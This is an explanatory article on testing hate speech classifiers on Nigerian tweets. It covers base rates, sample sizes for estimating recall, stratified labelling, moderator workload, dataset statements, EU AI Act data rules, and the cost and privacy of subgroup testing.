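Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data that are 31% hateful, the average for English research datasets, and uses it on Nigerian tweets, of which 0.16% are hateful. A post with a score of 90% would have only a 3% chance of being hateful. A post would need a score above 99.6% to be more likely hateful than not.

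Changing a classifier's threshold changes how many posts it flags, but not how it ranks them. If harmless greetings score higher than hateful posts, any threshold low enough to catch the hateful posts will also flag the greetings. Even the best classifier in *NAIJAHATE* had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%.

Editors who only want to limit their moderators' workload can set a threshold without labels, by sending the highest-scoring 1% of comments for review. Aiming for a particular precision or recall requires labeled comments. Editors should then choose the threshold on one set of comments and test it on another, since a threshold chosen to fit one sample usually does worse on the next.

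### What worked on Nigerian tweets

Tonneau and colleagues made the fullest comparison of these methods for a single country. They collected 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% of the tweets were in English and 7% in Pidgin. Four Nigerians from the country's largest ethnic groups labelled tweets, with three of them judging each one.

The team tested classifiers on 29,999 random tweets, on which a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.16%. XLM-T, NaijaXLM-T and BERTweet are language models pretrained on large numbers of tweets. XLM-T and NaijaXLM-T started as the same multilingual model.

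| Model | Tweets read in pretraining | Labels for fine-tuning | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 198 million, multilingual | American posts | 0.6% |
| XLM-T | 198 million, multilingual | Nigerian tweets from a protest movement and an election | 1.9% |
| XLM-T | 198 million, multilingual | Nigerian tweets, for hate against Fulani herdsmen | 3.3% |
| XLM-T | 198 million, multilingual | *NAIJAHATE* | 22.5% |
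| NaijaXLM-T | 198 million, Nigerian | *NAIJAHATE* | 33.1% |
| NaijaXLM-T | 2.2 billion, Nigerian | *NAIJAHATE* | 33.7% |
| BERTweet | English | *NAIJAHATE* | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Unknown | None | 3.1% |
| Perspective API | Unknown | Unknown | 4.3% |

Labels made the biggest difference. With XLM-T, replacing American labels with the new Nigerian ones raised average precision by about 22 points. Replacing multilingual tweets with Nigerian ones in pretraining added about 11 more, but then increasing the number of Nigerian tweets more than tenfold added almost nothing.

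Classifiers trained on the two older Nigerian datasets did no better than Perspective API, even though the labels came from the right country. Each dataset covered only one kind of hatred or a few events. A dataset for a new population has to cover the range of hatred found there.

Fine-tuning on the new labels also corrected the mistake over the Hausa greeting that contains an American slur. XLM-T made this mistake after fine-tuning on American posts, but not after fine-tuning on Nigerian ones. The model was not pretrained on any more Hausa in between, so a few thousand labels were enough to correct the mistake.

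BERTweet's result is a reason to doubt that every country needs its own language model. Tonneau and colleagues point out that most Nigerian tweets are in English, that BERTweet's vocabulary was designed for tweets, and that some of its pretraining tweets may have been Nigerian. But when they fine-tuned only on the less varied keyword sample, NaijaXLM-T did significantly better than BERTweet. Local pretraining may therefore be most useful to a team with few or poor labels.

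GPT-3.5 is a weak test of what LLMs can do now. Its instructions didn't define hate speech, and its score was the share of five runs in which it answered "hateful", so the score could take only six values. In 2026, Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a full definition and tested it on random tweets in eight languages. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision.

The same study suggests that a local classifier can lose its lead when the definition of hate changes. The one trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% in *HateDay*, far ahead of Perspective API. For the 2026 study, annotators labelled tweets from the same day according to Twitter's own policy, which protects a fixed list of groups. Perspective API then scored highest for Nigeria, at only 5%, so the local classifier scored no more than about that. Chance may explain some of this drop, because hateful Nigerian tweets are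 so rare. But the local classifier also lost the advantage of being tested on a definition of hate similar to its own, which probably mattered a good deal. The newspaper would therefore need labels based on its own rules for both training and testing.

### How many posts a test needs

The random sample in *NAIJAHATE* contained only 49 hateful tweets. To find out how many the newspaper would need, suppose it expects recall to be about 60% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence:

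hateful posts needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ margin² = 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92

If 0.16% of posts are hateful, finding 92 hateful posts, enough for a margin of error of about 10 points, takes about 57,600 random posts. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many random posts, or about 230,000. The margin is about 14 points with 49 hateful posts and about 17 with the 31 in *HateDay*'s Kenyan sample.

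The number depends heavily on how common hateful comments are. If they made up 2% of the newspaper's comments, 4,600 would be enough. The editors could first label 1,000 random comments to get a rough estimate of the rate.

The false positive rate is much easier to measure than recall, because almost every random post is harmless. With 2,000 harmless posts, the margin of error on a false positive rate of 1% is less than half a percentage point. A small test could therefore show that a classifier rarely flags harmless posts while leaving its recall almost unknown.

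A random sample of posts also gives a widely read post the same weight as one that nobody saw. To estimate how much hatred readers encounter, Tonneau and colleagues drew additional samples in which a tweet's chance of selection was proportional to its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The newspaper could do the same with comments.

### Cheaper samples and their bias

A test set built by searching for insults would be quick to collect but badly misleading. Of the 49 hateful tweets in the random Nigerian sample, 46 contained none of the words on the team's keyword list. A classifier that recognised only the listed words could find every hateful post in a keyword-based test but only about 6% of those on the platform.

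Another option is to label the posts that classifiers score highest. Tonneau and colleagues pooled the top-scoring tweets from ten models, and half of the 1,965 tweets with an agreed label were hateful. The small version of NaijaXLM-T had an average precision of 90.2% on this pool, compared with 33.1% on random tweets. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both, so such a pool can help developers choose a classifier. But scores on the pool cannot show how well that classifier will work, partly because a random ranking would score about 50%.

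A less biased method is to label more high-scoring posts than low-scoring ones, then weight the results by each group's actual share of all posts. Reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of Nigerian tweets would find 60% of the hateful ones, and the table shows how to estimate that percentage to within 10 percentage points with the least labeling.

| Tweets, ranked by score | Share of all hateful tweets | Hateful tweets per 10,000 | Tweets to label |
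|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 60% | 960 | 2,700 |
| Next 9% | 16% | 28 | 6,600 |
| Remaining 90% | 24% | 4 | 25,500 |

The total of about 35,000 is 40% less than a simple random sample would require. The saving is not larger because the main uncertainty is how many hateful tweets the classifier missed, and estimating that requires reading many low-scoring tweets. An evaluation that skips them will overestimate recall. The calculation is approximate because a developer would have to guess the rates in advance and would find only about 11 hateful tweets in the last group.

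### How much moderators would have to read

Moderators who read the top 1% of Nigerian tweets, about 9,200 a day, would find roughly 880 hateful ones, so more than nine in ten of the tweets they read would not be hateful. Extending the review to the top 10% would add 82,800 tweets but only about 240 hateful ones, or about one in 350.

The number of moderators this requires is:

moderators = posts to review × reviewers per post ÷ (posts per hour × hours per day)

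Tonneau and colleagues assume three reviewers per post, 100 posts an hour and an eight-hour day. On those assumptions, Nigerian Twitter would need about 35 moderators to review the top 1% of posts and 345 to review the top 10%. Using one reviewer per post would cut both numbers by two thirds, but no other reviewer could then correct that person's mistakes.

The team also simulated a system that ranks tweets by the hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus early engagement, so that moderators first see the hateful tweets that are spreading. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing a large share of that engagement would have taken about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

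When a classifier's precision is poor, moderators can review the posts it flags instead of having them deleted automatically. A false positive then takes up a moderator's time but does not remove a reader's comment. Review does not catch hateful posts that the classifier scores low, because nobody reviews those. Reading hateful posts all day can also harm the moderators.

### Recording where the data came from

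A developer can often spot a mismatch between a dataset and the new population before testing, if the dataset's creators have described the data. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every dataset come with a statement explaining why its creators chose the texts, which varieties of language the texts contain, who wrote them and in what situation, and who labelled them. They suggested a long version to accompany the data and a short one for papers and products that use it.

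A short statement for *NAIJAHATE* might read: "The dataset contains tweets from 2007 to 2023 by users who gave a Nigerian location. They are mostly in English, with some Pidgin, Hausa and Yoruba. A Hausa man, a Hausa-Fulani woman, an Igbo man and a Yoruba woman labelled them, following written rules." From this, a developer in Kenya would know that neither the writers nor the annotators were Kenyan, and a developer in Lagos would know that smaller ethnic groups had no annotator.

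Such statements could have prevented some of the confusion over English hate speech datasets. Tonneau and colleagues found that the creators of these datasets rarely reported where both the posts and the annotators came from. But a statement describes a dataset and does not measure a classifier's errors. A developer can also publish an accurate statement and still use the dataset for a population it doesn't represent.

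Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. A company selling a program to screen job applications in Ireland therefore could not rely on American applications without considering how Irish ones differ.

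The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, marking students' work and assessing people's creditworthiness. It does not include ordinary hate speech moderation or news sorting, so Article 10 would not cover most of the classifiers in hate speech research. The article also sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently representative".

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

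### Cost, privacy and ever smaller groups

The most practical objection to adapting and testing a classifier is the cost. The annotators for *NAIJAHATE* earned $12 an hour. If they labelled 100 tweets an hour and three people judged each one, labelling the 4,012 training tweets would cost about $1,400 and labelling a test set of 57,600 random tweets about $20,700. A newspaper could easily afford the training set but perhaps not the test set. Organisations with the same problem could share a test set, as long as their rules and readers were similar enough.

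The objection is much weaker for a large platform. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or around $66 million a year. For all eight languages in the study, the figure was 7.9%. These estimates assume that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review, although trained annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful.

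Privacy is a more serious problem, because comparing errors across groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. A file linking Nigerian users to their ethnicity or religion could endanger them if it leaked. Guessing these traits from names or language avoids asking users, but the guesses are often wrong and the file is still sensitive. Annotators need protection too, even in a dataset that omits their names. If only one of them is an Igbo man, his colleagues could identify every judgement he made.

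Researchers can reduce the privacy risk of collecting demographic data by asking volunteers to donate posts along with information about themselves, storing the two separately, publishing only totals for each group, and deleting the personal details after the test. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use data such as ethnicity and religion to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

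The last objection is that populations can always be divided further. Nigerians differ by ethnicity, religion, sex and age, and a classifier that works for most of them may fail for young Hausa women. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) describes how quickly data run out when researchers combine such traits. Four ethnic groups, two religions, two sexes and three age bands make 48 combinations, and estimating recall for each to within 10 points would take almost 2.8 million random posts.

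This is a good argument against measuring recall for every subgroup, but it doesn't rule out all subgroup testing. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of one group's harmless posts and 10% of another's, a test with about 430 harmless posts from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The newspaper could therefore check many groups for false positives and save the expensive recall tests for the few where it has reason to expect low recall, such as commenters who write mainly in Pidgin or groups that are frequent targets of hatred.
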